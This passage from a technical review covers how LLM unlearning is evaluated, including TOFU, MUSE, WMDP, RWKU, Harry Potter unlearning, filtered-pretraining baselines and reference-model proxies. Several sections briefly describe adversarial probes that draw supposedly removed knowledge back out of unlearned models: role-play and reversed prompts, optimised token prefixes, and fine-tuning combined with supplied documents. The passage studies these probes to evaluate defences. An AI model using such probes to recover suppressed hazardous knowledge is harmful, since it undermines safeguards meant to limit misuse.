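In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real texts. Their News dataset consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, and they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which came out before then. For Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is articles from a fan wiki about the series. They started from ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data did not include the novels. The training data for the retrained Books model therefore includes a good deal of text about Harry Potter, but not the novels.

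MUSE has six criteria, of which only the one for privacy includes the retrained model in its formula:

| Criterion | What the evaluator measures | Retrained model in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| No verbatim memorisation | ROUGE overlap between the model's continuation of a forget-set text and the real one | No |
| No knowledge memorisation | ROUGE overlap on questions about the forget set | No |
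| No privacy leakage | Membership inference AUC relative to the retrained model's | Yes |
| Utility | ROUGE overlap on questions about the retain set | No |
| Scalability | Change in utility as the forget set grows from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens | No |
| Sustainability | Change in utility over four successive deletion requests | No |

Lee and colleagues report that the retrained model scored well above zero for both kinds of memorisation. On News, the original model scored 63.9 for knowledge memorisation and the retrained model 33.1. Gradient ascent and NPO both scored 0.0, which is perfect if lower is better, but both models also scored 0.0 for utility.

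Ranking methods by their distance from the retrained model gives different results. Gradient ascent with training on the retain set came close on knowledge, at 31.0, but its verbatim score was 4.9, compared with 20.8 for the retrained model. On Books, a version of NPO with a term that keeps its predictions on the retain set near the original model's came fairly close on both measures. It scored 17.0 for verbatim overlap and 25.0 for knowledge, compared with 14.3 and 28.9 for the retrained model. However, its utility was 44.6, compared with the retrained model's 74.5.

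Lee and colleagues also used the retrained model to decide when to stop unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO and their variants. They stopped after the first pass through the data that left utility below the retrained model's, or after ten passes if none did. A developer without a retrained model cannot apply that rule, so the same methods might do better or worse in deployment.

### What happens without the retrained model

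TOFU supplies a retrained reference model, but Yoon and colleagues cite later papers that use the benchmark without it and count a failure to reproduce the stored answers as forgetting. These papers test whether the model no longer gives those answers to a fixed list of questions, rather than whether it matches a retrained model.

A very simple program can pass the weaker test. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It searches each question and answer for the full name of an author in the forget set and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." The filter blocked every forget-set question when the set covered 2 or 10 authors, and 99.7% when it covered 20, missing one item that contained only a surname. It blocked none of the retain-set questions.

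This result would fail TOFU's full test. The filter gives any answer containing the name a probability of zero, which leaves the truth ratio undefined. The filter also refuses to answer, whereas a retrained model usually makes something up.

Testing on fixed question lists was already widespread in 2024. Thaker and colleagues found that 82% of 72 unlearning papers from that year relied on separate forget and retain questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP.

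### Asking about two authors at once

Every TOFU question is about a single author, so a method can do well by recognising forget-set questions and treating them differently, without changing what the model knows. To test this, Thaker and colleagues combined two questions in one prompt, one about an author in the forget set and one about an author in the retain set.

Given a pair like this, the retrained model named the retained author correctly and gave an invented description of the other. A model with refusal training replied only that it was not sure it could help, so it failed to give the answer it should have kept. ECO uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and then corrupts the model's input. Its classifier did not flag the pair, so the model named both authors, including the one it should have forgotten.

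ECO's answer proves that the model still had the information, while the refusal shows only that the method cannot separate the two subjects. Over a larger set of pairs, scores on the retained question fell sharply for both methods. Gradient ascent's score was much more stable, though it started lower.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) expanded the idea into a benchmark called BLUR, with 400 combined prompts for TOFU, 200 for Harry Potter and 1,702 for real celebrities. Existing methods performed much worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks, and simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones. Some of the apparent progress on the original benchmarks may therefore have come from fitting their question format.

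With TOFU, the retrained model shows what a good answer to a combined prompt looks like, but other mixed questions have no such guide. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned how to make bioweapons. If a user asks it whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines, it is unclear whether the model should answer, because Botox is made from botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon.

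### Comparing everything the model might say

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, object that forget quality depends on which answers the evaluator chooses to score. They used gradient ascent to remove two TOFU authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They report the logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is a perfect match and lower is worse. Forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still repeated training answers word for word, including one that described an author's father as a florist and his mother as a game developer. When they scored the original wording instead of the paraphrases, forget quality was −31.05.

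A score of −5.03 is still well short of the 0.05 threshold, so this model would not have passed TOFU's test. But a researcher comparing the two scores would have seen a large improvement despite little or no forgetting. Using paraphrases avoids the inflated probability of the training text, but misses a model that has kept exactly that text.

Their alternative, called FADE, does not use stored answers. For each question, the evaluator samples 100 answers from the retrained model and calculates how much more probable that model finds them than the unlearned model does. The evaluator then does the same in the other direction and adds the two averages:

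FADE = average of log(P_retrained ÷ P_unlearned) over the retrained model's answers + average of log(P_unlearned ÷ P_retrained) over the unlearned model's answers

Suppose only two answers are possible. The retrained model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the unlearned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The first average is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. The second is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. FADE is their sum, 0.88, and it would be 0 if the two models gave identical probabilities. Two retrained models differ a little by chance, so Cho and colleagues trained three with different random seeds and used the FADE between them as a realistic target.

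None of the five methods tested on TOFU brought FADE near its target. With NPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer refusals to the true answers, FADE often levelled off far above the target. With gradient ascent, alone or combined with training on the retain set, FADE rose as unlearning went on, which means the models were moving away from the retrained model they were supposed to match.

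For example, Cho and colleagues asked for the profession of an invented author's father and recorded the negative log-probability of answers that were likely under a retrained model. Lower values mean more probable answers.

| Answer | Retrained, three seeds | DPO | NPO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 1.2, 2.8, 6.4 | 14.4 | 25.1 | 1,856 |
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9, 0.9, 1.7 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 2,112 |
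| An accountant | 4.1, 4.2, 6.8 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 1,608 |

The retrained models do not know the answer but make similar guesses, while the unlearned models can no longer guess normally. The first retrained model gives "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30%, and the model unlearned with DPO gives it less than one in a million. One of the DPO model's most likely replies is that its understanding does not cover the subject. The model unlearned with gradient ascent repeats the word "narratives".

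FADE provides strong evidence that these models differ from a retrained one. It provides much weaker evidence that they retain information about the fictional authors, because a change in style or a tendency to refuse also increases the distance it measures. A developer who promised only non-disclosure might therefore accept a high FADE score. Computing FADE also requires a retrained model, so it is possible only in settings like TOFU's.

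### Indirect questions

After unlearning, a model may fail to answer a direct question but still give the same information when asked indirectly. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) build a test for this from the original model's own knowledge. They ask the original model about a person, convert its replies into simple facts, and then ask about the people and things those facts mention, which produces a network of linked facts. A test question can use one link ("Who wrote *The Shining*?") or two ("Who wrote the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance?"). The researchers also vary the names, for example replacing Stephen King with Stephen Edwin King. They use only questions that the original model can answer.

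They applied the test to the fictional authors in TOFU and to the celebrities in RWKU, a benchmark about real people. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for the celebrities, with twelve unlearning methods and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Average after unlearning | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
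| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |

As questions require more steps, the original model's accuracy falls but the unlearned models' accuracy rises. After unlearning, accuracy was about a fifth of the original model's on one-step questions and two fifths on three-step questions. ULD, which came close to a perfect score on TOFU's two-author set, shows the same trend. Replacing the names of the people and things in the middle of a two-step question with other names raised average accuracy by a further 2.4 points.

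Shah and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which is that unlearning mainly disrupts the route a model uses for direct questions. They decoded the model's internal activations and found that it usually identifies the answer to a one-step question in its middle layers. With two-step questions, it resolves the first link in early layers and the second in later ones.

Their ranking of methods agreed well with existing benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.87 on RWKU and 0.79 on TOFU. Direct questions therefore seem to identify the better methods reasonably well but to overstate how much any of them removes.

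How much they overstate it is uncertain, because nobody has a retrained model for these celebrities. A longer question contains more clues, and a model that never saw the forget set might use them to work out some answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a fact that seemed erased can be inferred from related facts, even when the model has low confidence in them. Asking both an unlearned model and a retrained one indirect questions about TOFU authors could show how many of the correct answers come from such inference.

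### From fine-tuning to pretraining

TOFU and MUSE test whether a method can remove material that a model learned recently, in a few passes over a small dataset. Much of what people want to remove was learned during pretraining, from many documents. Maini and colleagues describe the restriction to fine-tuning as a limitation "by design", since it lets them control what the model has seen. *PULSE* (2025) warns that knowledge from pretraining and knowledge from fine-tuning may differ significantly in how hard they are to unlearn.

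The most direct comparison comes from models that process images as well as text. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) paired real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. The model knew the real items from pretraining and learned the invented ones through fine-tuning. During unlearning, it lost the fine-tuned knowledge much faster. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuned facts are fairly isolated, so a method can succeed by reversing the fine-tuning, while pretrained facts are entangled with other useful knowledge.

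Recency alone is probably not the reason. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues described earlier, gradient ascent had the least effect on the dataset the model had learned last, although all four datasets came from fine-tuning. The number and variety of documents behind a fact seem a more likely cause, but neither experiment isolates their effect.

Fine-tuning also makes the scores harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues point out that models tend to lose older knowledge whenever they train on something new (catastrophic forgetting). This may cause some of the fall in forget-set scores. A useful control would be to train the original model for the same number of steps on unrelated text and measure how much it forgets. TOFU's fictional authors are also not fully independent, since *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) finds that training on some of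 them can teach a model about others.

Some methods may work on both pretrained knowledge and inserted facts, but this has to be tested for each method. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports that its method removed pretrained knowledge and also facts about 20 fictional authors from TOFU, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning.

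If fine-tuned knowledge is generally easier to remove, a failure on TOFU is more informative than a success. A method that cannot remove 20 invented authors is unlikely to remove a subject that appears in thousands of documents, but success in removing those authors does not show that it could. Thaker and colleagues nevertheless recommend concentrating on fine-tuned data, because retraining is possible there and gives an accurate baseline. That advice suits the company with 4,000 customer records, whose problem closely resembles TOFU's, but it is much less useful to a newspaper whose articles, quotations and paraphrases are spread through a pretraining dataset.

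## Benchmarks of hazardous and real-world knowledge

Researchers who test the removal of knowledge acquired in pretraining usually have no retrained model. Three well-known tests start from existing models that already contain knowledge of the subject: hazardous science in WMDP, famous people in RWKU, and the Harry Potter novels in a 2023 experiment. Each test replaces the missing reference with an assumption about how a model without that knowledge would behave. In WMDP, it would guess at random among four options. In RWKU, its answers would share no words with the correct ones. In the Harry Potter experiment, it would write nothing specific to the books.

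### Hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 four-option questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions test knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, borders on it or forms part of it, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that experts flagged as sensitive.

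An unlearning method does not train on the questions. For biology, it receives a collection of research papers, including those the questions were based on, and has to remove the model's knowledge of the whole subject. Li and colleagues tested CUT, an early version of RMU. CUT compares the model's internal activations when a prompt describes it as a novice in the subject with those when a prompt describes it as an expert. It then trains the model to shift its activations towards the novice's whenever it processes hazardous text.

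CUT reduced the accuracy of Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Three older methods left biology accuracy between 45% and 60%. CUT was less precise on topics close to the target, greatly reducing accuracy on MMLU's introductory questions about virology and computer security.

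Li and colleagues describe WMDP scores after CUT as nearly random, taking 25% as the floor. Yoon and colleagues class WMDP as a test of suppression because it has no defined forget set.

### What models trained without the material score

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence about WMDP's real floor in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

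| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |

The models trained on filtered data had seen little or none of the material, but they still scored about 40% on the full test. Their margin over chance was more than half that of the unfiltered model, which beat chance by 28 points.

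Much of the remainder comes from the way the questions are written. Always choosing the longest option gives 46%. O'Brien and colleagues also showed three larger models only the options, and they chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, which are the "guessable" ones in the table. With those 405 removed, the filtered models still scored about 34%. Their score fell to around 25% only when the researchers hid the options and compared the probability of each answer separately, on the 1,076 questions that allow this.

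A score near 25% on the full test is therefore more likely to show over-unlearning than a match with a model that never saw the material. Zephyr scores 29.3% after CUT, about ten points below the filtered models. The gap is only a rough guide because the models differ, but Zephyr started with a higher score and would probably do at least as well as the filtered models if it had never seen the material. More capable models would likely score higher still, because they are better at spotting weak options.

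O'Brien and colleagues also compared models within a single family. They applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does, to their unfiltered model. The resulting model scored slightly below the filtered models on the 868 less guessable questions, but slightly above them when the options were hidden. If the filtered models mark the floor, circuit breaking went below it only on the multiple-choice version.

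The filtered models only approximate a true retrained model. The filter began with 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from WMDP's collection of hazardous papers. Under the strong filter, the researchers dropped every document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. On labelled test documents, this rule caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The filter therefore removed a lot of ordinary biology that a true retrained model would have been trained on, which may make the filtered models' scores too low. Any hazardous documents that the filter missed would have the opposite effect.

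The replacement text differed too. The researchers repeated some of the remaining data to keep the amount of training equal. For the weak filter, they also filled gaps in the final training stage with documents that contained flagged terms but were judged harmless by a second classifier.

They ruled out the possibility that scores were lower because filtering had removed practice with multiple-choice questions. Training both an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 such questions raised each model's accuracy on the 868 benchmark questions by about two points and left the gap between them unchanged.

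The computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. A reference of this kind is therefore affordable for small research models, but the resulting floor does not apply to commercial models.

### Famous people

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 famous people as the unlearning targets for *RWKU*, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. An unlearning method receives only the original model and the name of a person to forget, with no forget set or retain set. Jin and colleagues argue that supplying sensitive text again could leak it. They suggest that developers have the original model write texts about the person and then unlearn those texts.

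The benchmark tests forgetting with 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts. The adversarial prompts use tricks such as role play or reversing the question. Another 11,379 prompts test related knowledge that the model should keep. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia pages, and the researchers kept only those that an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already answered correctly. For the fill-in-the-blank sentences, the score is the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and lower is better.

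Keeping only correctly answered questions ensures there is something to forget, but it also keeps questions the model guessed correctly. Suppose GPT-4 drafts 1,000 questions, of which 200 are guessable from their wording. If the model has learned 500 of the answers, including 100 of the guessable ones, and correctly guesses the other 100 guessable ones, the benchmark keeps 600 questions. A model never trained on text about these people would get 200 of the 600 right, or 33%, compared with 20% of the original 1,000. An evaluator who expects a score of zero after successful unlearning would therefore reward over-unlearning.

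After unlearning, models tested on RWKU revealed more when given fill-in-the-blank and adversarial prompts than when asked direct questions. This suggests that direct questions miss some of the remaining knowledge, although a sentence with one blank also gives a guessing model more clues. Of the six methods that Jin and colleagues tested, gradient ascent, NPO and a simple prompt-based method did relatively well. The prompt-based method leaves the parameters unchanged, as the filter did on TOFU. Yoon and colleagues accordingly interpret RWKU as a test of how robustly a method suppresses knowledge.

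### Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat forget the Harry Potter books by fine-tuning it on text with names and terms from the series replaced by generic expressions. Given the start of a sentence about Harry's two best friends, the original model continues with Ron and Hermione, while the fine-tuned model continues with "a talking cat and a dragon".

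The Familiarity score measures forgetting. GPT-4 grades each continuation from 0 to 3 according to how much it reveals about the books beyond what was in the prompt. A grade of 3 counts as 1, a grade of 2 counts as 0.2, and lower grades count as 0. Familiarity is the average of these values. For example, if 5 of 100 continuations get a 3 and another 20 get a 2, the score is (5 + 4)/100 = 0.09. The unlearned model scored about this much, 77% lower than the original model.

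Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, suspected that Familiarity favours this method, because a high score requires writing terms specific to Harry Potter and the fine-tuning had trained the model not to write them. They therefore used GPT-4 to create 1,239 trivia questions about the books. On short-answer questions, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. On two-option questions, where the model only had to reply "A" or "B", the gap between the two models was much smaller than under Familiarity.

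The short-answer result is strong evidence that unlearning failed, even though nobody knows how a model never trained on the books would score. If the original model's score reflects knowledge of the books, an unlearned model that matches it has kept most of that knowledge. The two-option questions are weaker evidence because guessing gives 50% and some of the wrong options had little to do with Harry Potter.

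The fine-tuning did change what the model wrote. Lynch and colleagues told the original model to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter, and this reduced Familiarity less than the fine-tuning had. The fine-tuning also caused unintended losses on related subjects. When they adapted the score to five of these, the unlearned model did worse on four, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

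### Three ways to score the same question

The researchers reached a different verdict on the Harry Potter model when they changed the questions. Multiple-choice tests can lead to different verdicts even with the same questions, because evaluators use different rules to decide which answer a model chose.

| Rule | What the model is given | What counts as its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | The question and four lettered options | The letter from A to D with the highest probability of coming next |
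| Answer-text probability | The question alone | The option whose text has the highest average log-probability per token |
| Open generation | The question, with or without the options | Whatever the model writes, which the evaluator compares with the correct answer |

WMDP scores each answer by the probability of its letter. The answer-text rule instead scores an answer of n tokens by (1/n) × log P(answer | question). Dividing by n corrects for length, as the root does in TOFU's truth ratio.

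Suppose the question is which organ makes insulin, with "liver" as option A and "pancreas" as option B. After unlearning, a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.03 and every other letter less, so its answer by letter probability is "liver", which is wrong. When the prompt leaves out the options, the model gives "liver" a probability of 0.3 and the three tokens of "pancreas" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The average log-probability per token is −1.20 for "liver" and −0.48 for "pancreas", so the model is right by answer-text probability. If it writes a string of symbols when asked to answer freely, it fails under open generation.

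In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, the researchers put an optimised string of tokens before each WMDP biology question to draw out knowledge from an unlearned model. With the same string, accuracy was 53.9% by letter probability but 26.3% by open generation. An evaluator who used only letter probabilities would conclude that most of the knowledge was still there, while one who read the written answers would see much less of it. The string may itself add information, so neither figure isolates what the model retained.

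Chance accuracy is 25% when a model chooses among four options. A model that writes its own answer without seeing the options would seldom be right by luck, so 26.3% on such a test could be well above chance.

The choice of rule for judging answers can also reverse a ranking of methods. In another experiment, the researchers looked for the shortest extra text that would make a model answer correctly, and counted a success when the text was short enough. They used 100 questions from each WMDP subject to compare the original Zephyr model with versions unlearned by NPO and RMU. When the correct letter only had to be more probable than the other three, both methods reduced the success rate a little. When it had to be the most probable token in the vocabulary, both reduced it a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU generally reduced the success rate, but NPO tended to raise it above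 the original model's.

### Twelve methods compared

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) applied twelve unlearning methods to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested them on WMDP with both multiple-choice questions and open answers. A separate language model judged whether each open answer implied the correct one, and 70% of the original model's answers did. Two other judges produced much the same pattern across methods.

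They conclude that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning worked. NPO and RMU had similar accuracy when scored by letter probability (28% and 27%), but 16% of RMU's open-ended answers still implied the correct answer, compared with 2% of NPO's. A model trained with ELM to respond like a novice in the subject still gave the correct answer 38% of the time.

The open answers can also mislead. In one example, the NPO model answered a question by repeating a meaningless string. Fan and colleagues found that NPO reduces the scores of all four letters to similarly low levels, while RMU mostly changes their order. A low score for NPO may therefore mean that the model can no longer answer anything sensibly. Their test on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, supports this. The scores are in per cent.

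| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice (lower is better) | 36 | 32 |
| WMDP, open answers (lower is better) | 28 | 34 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 72 | 76 |
| GSM8K, written answers to maths problems | 0 | 90 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 14 | 45 |

The two methods look similar on the multiple-choice tests, but the model unlearned with NPO could not solve any of the maths problems, which are unrelated to hazardous biology.

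Methods that train a model to refuse have the opposite problem. As a group, they did worst on multiple choice, probably because a model trained to write "I don't know" cannot do so when it has to pick a letter. One of them, IDK+AP, gave the correct answer in only 7% of its open replies. Someone who wants non-disclosure in ordinary conversation would rate it highly, but the multiple-choice results would matter more to someone worried about what the parameters still hold.

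These results don't show what a model without the hazardous knowledge would score on the open-ended questions. Some of RMU's 16% could come from general biology knowledge. Running the same open-ended test on the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* would help show how much.

### When the aim is to reduce misuse

A developer who wants to prevent misuse has little reason to care whether the model matches a retrained one. Nobody has asked for particular documents to be deleted, and scoring below the retrained model does not expose anyone's private records. If a retrained model could still answer 40% of the questions correctly using general biology, the developer might prefer a model that could not.

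Li and colleagues defend WMDP by arguing that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They say a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. They also suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved researchers, which would reduce the harm from removing too much knowledge.

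The models were also tested on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish, to check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Both before and after CUT, the models' accuracy on the private questions was similar to their accuracy on the public ones. This is useful evidence that the effect extends beyond the published test. However, the private questions came from the same process and the models also answered them by letter, so a method that merely disrupts the choice of letters would appear to work equally well on both sets.

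Evaluating unlearning as a defence against misuse therefore does not require a retrained model, but it does require broader testing of what the model can still do. A low score is weak evidence of missing knowledge if the model fails only on multiple-choice questions. A developer would also need to see low scores on written answers and normal performance on unrelated writing tasks to know that the model has lost the hazardous capability and not just the ability to answer.

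Matching a retrained model might not be enough for safety. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with the relevant abstract. The filtered models had learned little about the subject in training, but they answered well because they could read the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, which supports using suppression when an attacker can supply documents. But no combination of filtering and circuit breaking withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model on hazardous papers and supplied the abstract.

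## Comparing with the original model and other stand-ins

The most common evaluation compares the unlearned model with the original. Researchers score both on forget-set questions and treat the drop as the amount forgotten. The original model's score is useful as a ceiling because it shows how a model with all the knowledge performs, but it doesn't show how a model that was never trained on the forget set would score.

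Suppose the original model scores 64% on a test and the unlearned model scores 30%, a drop of 34 points. If the floor is 25%, complete forgetting would be a drop of 39 points, so the method has gone 87% of the way. With the same two scores and a floor of 40%, complete forgetting would be a drop of only 24 points, so the method has gone 142% of the way and over-unlearned. Some researchers assume a value for the floor, such as the accuracy of about 25% that *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) treats as ideal, but the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues scored well above that.

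A model can also move away from the original without getting closer to the retrained model. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, which had to forget 20 of TOFU's invented authors. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether the unlearned model's answer was closest in meaning to the true answer, the retrained model's answer or one of several other wrong answers. After unlearning with RMU, 92% of answers were closest to an answer other than the true one, up from 19% for the original model. But only 8% were closest to the retrained model's answer, down from 14% before unlearning. RMU often made the model refuse to answer, which a retrained model would not do.

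*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) scores a model by its distance from the retrained model, measured as the sum of the accuracy gaps between them on the forget set and the retain set. Moving further from the original model therefore doesn't improve the score by itself.

The original model is still useful as a control, because if it passes a test for forgetting, that test cannot show that an unlearned model has forgotten anything. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends reporting the original model's results next to those of the retrained and unlearned models.

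### Earlier checkpoints

Developers routinely save checkpoints during training, so one from before the model trained on the forget set may already exist. Yoon and colleagues accept the strongest such checkpoint as a proxy.

An earlier checkpoint is a perfect reference if the model has trained on nothing but the forget set since. This is the case in RESTOR, a benchmark whose documents contain false claims about well-known people and things. Rezaei and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents, and its accuracy on 1,051 questions about the same subjects fell from 64.8% to 44.3%. Unlearning should bring the original model's 44.3% back up to the checkpoint's 64.8%. NPO raised accuracy to 48.5%. GradDiff changed it more, but in the wrong direction, lowering it to 26.1%.

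Usually the model was also trained on data it should keep. In the customer example, the pretrained model was trained on neither the customer's 40 records nor the other 3,960. It lacks information about the company's products and the style of its records, so it would differ from even a perfectly unlearned model.

*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) uses the model before fine-tuning as a lower reference and the original model as an upper one. After unlearning a set of texts, the researchers asked the model about similar texts that were not in the training data, and its scores were between those of the two reference models. That could mean some influence of the forgotten texts remained, but only if the model before fine-tuning scores about as well as a retrained model would.

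The longer the gap between the checkpoint and the final model, the more other training separates them. Rezaei and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much this matters. Their unlearning method fine-tunes a checkpoint on the forget set, records how the parameters change, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original model's parameters. They tried checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2's pretraining, which covered about four trillion tokens. The unlearned model gave acceptable answers to 82% of questions about the retained authors when they used the last checkpoint before TOFU, but only 64% when they used a checkpoint taken after 500 billion tokens. Checkpoints from the last few hundred billion tokens worked about as well as the last one.

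Whether the checkpoint has seen the forget set matters more. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. Forget quality was 0.70 when they applied their method with a checkpoint from before TOFU, but about 10⁻⁹ with one from between the two stages, which had already been trained on TOFU. For a document from pretraining, a suitable checkpoint may not exist, because copies and paraphrases of it can appear at any point in the data.

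### Retraining one stage or a smaller model

If the forget set entered during fine-tuning, a developer can repeat only that stage, as *TOFU* and *MUSE* do. *DUSK* (2025) does the same with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. If other stages followed, the developer has to repeat those as well. In the web-text experiment, Rezaei and colleagues trained their reference model on the retained authors and then on the web text.

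This reference is much better than the pretrained model alone because it includes the effect of the retained data. But it assumes that the forget set was absent from pretraining. If the pretraining data included a newspaper's articles, the partly retrained model would have learned from them too, and the floor would be too high.

For knowledge from pretraining, researchers can retrain a smaller model from scratch, as O'Brien and colleagues did. *DETER* (2026) pretrained models of up to one billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. It compared models trained on filtered data with models unlearned by RMU, and with models whose training also actively suppressed the subject. Suppression made the knowledge substantially harder to restore by fine-tuning than filtering or RMU did, at every size tested.

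A developer who applies such results to a much larger model assumes that they do not depend on size. That assumption seems more reasonable for a ranking of methods that holds at several sizes than for the floor itself, which probably rises with a model's ability.

### Held-out data in place of a held-out model

An evaluator can also keep the original model and change the data. Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, estimated how a retrained model would perform on the forget set by testing the original model on similar text that it had not seen. They call this approximate retraining. It requires two assumptions:

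1. The retrained model would perform about as well as the original on unseen text, because the forget set is a tiny part of the training data.
2. The retrained model would find the forget set about as hard as the unseen text, because it trained on neither.

They tested this on Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model whose developers gave them a sample of its pretraining data. The scores are perplexities. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

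| Forget set | Original model on the forget set | Original model on unseen text | Unseen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 arXiv papers | 3.65 | 3.69 | Papers from August 2023 |
| 2,000 GitHub code files | 2.40 | 3.42 | Files uploaded in November 2023 |
| 100 books | 7.62 | 10.11 | 50 more recent books |

The first assumption is reasonable here because even the books came to only about 12 million of the three trillion pretraining tokens. The second is weaker because the unseen text is newer. Recent code may use libraries that weren't in the training data, which would make it harder to predict than the forget set. Code files and passages from books also tend to have copies elsewhere in the training data, and a retrained model would learn from those. Both effects would put the true floor below the estimates of 3.42 and 10.11, so a method that reaches the estimates has probably over-unlearned.

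For the arXiv papers, the original model is already within about 1% of the estimated floor, so almost any model would pass this test, even one with no unlearning.

Yao and colleagues also used the estimates to choose each method's learning rate, so an unlearned model's close match in perplexity is not independent evidence of success. Other scores are more informative. On the GitHub files, gradient ascent raised perplexity to 3.53, slightly past the estimated floor, but the share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell only from 80.7% to 78.2%, about a third of the way to the estimate of 72.9%. Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives a few tokens tiny probabilities, even if it predicts most others as well as before.

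The first assumption fails when the forget set is an entire subject. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) considers removing all code written in C. The original model would do well on new C programs because it has read many others, whereas a model retrained without any C would not.

It also notes that developers rarely disclose how they filter their data, which makes it hard to find text that a model has definitely not seen. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses this by splitting a pool of held-out examples in two, treating one half as retained data and the other as unseen data. An outside evaluator cannot check whether either description is correct.

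### DCUE: correcting an earlier checkpoint

Miao and colleagues combine an earlier checkpoint with held-out data in a metric called Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation (DCUE). They designed it for companies that fine-tune an open model on private records. The open model serves as the checkpoint, and the company needs similar records that it left out of fine-tuning to use as validation data.

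1. GPT-4o mini picks out the core tokens of each answer, the few that actually answer the question. From "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer", it keeps "civil" and "engineer". In a manual check of 200 extractions from each dataset, 97% were right for the forget set and 96% for the validation data.
2. The evaluator records the probability that the unlearned model and the checkpoint each give to every core token.
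3. The evaluator calculates the KS distance between the two models' probabilities, once on the forget set (S_forget) and once on the validation data (S_val).
4. The corrected distance is S_forget − min(S_val, S_forget).
5. A KS test converts the corrected distance into a p-value. A high value counts as successful unlearning.

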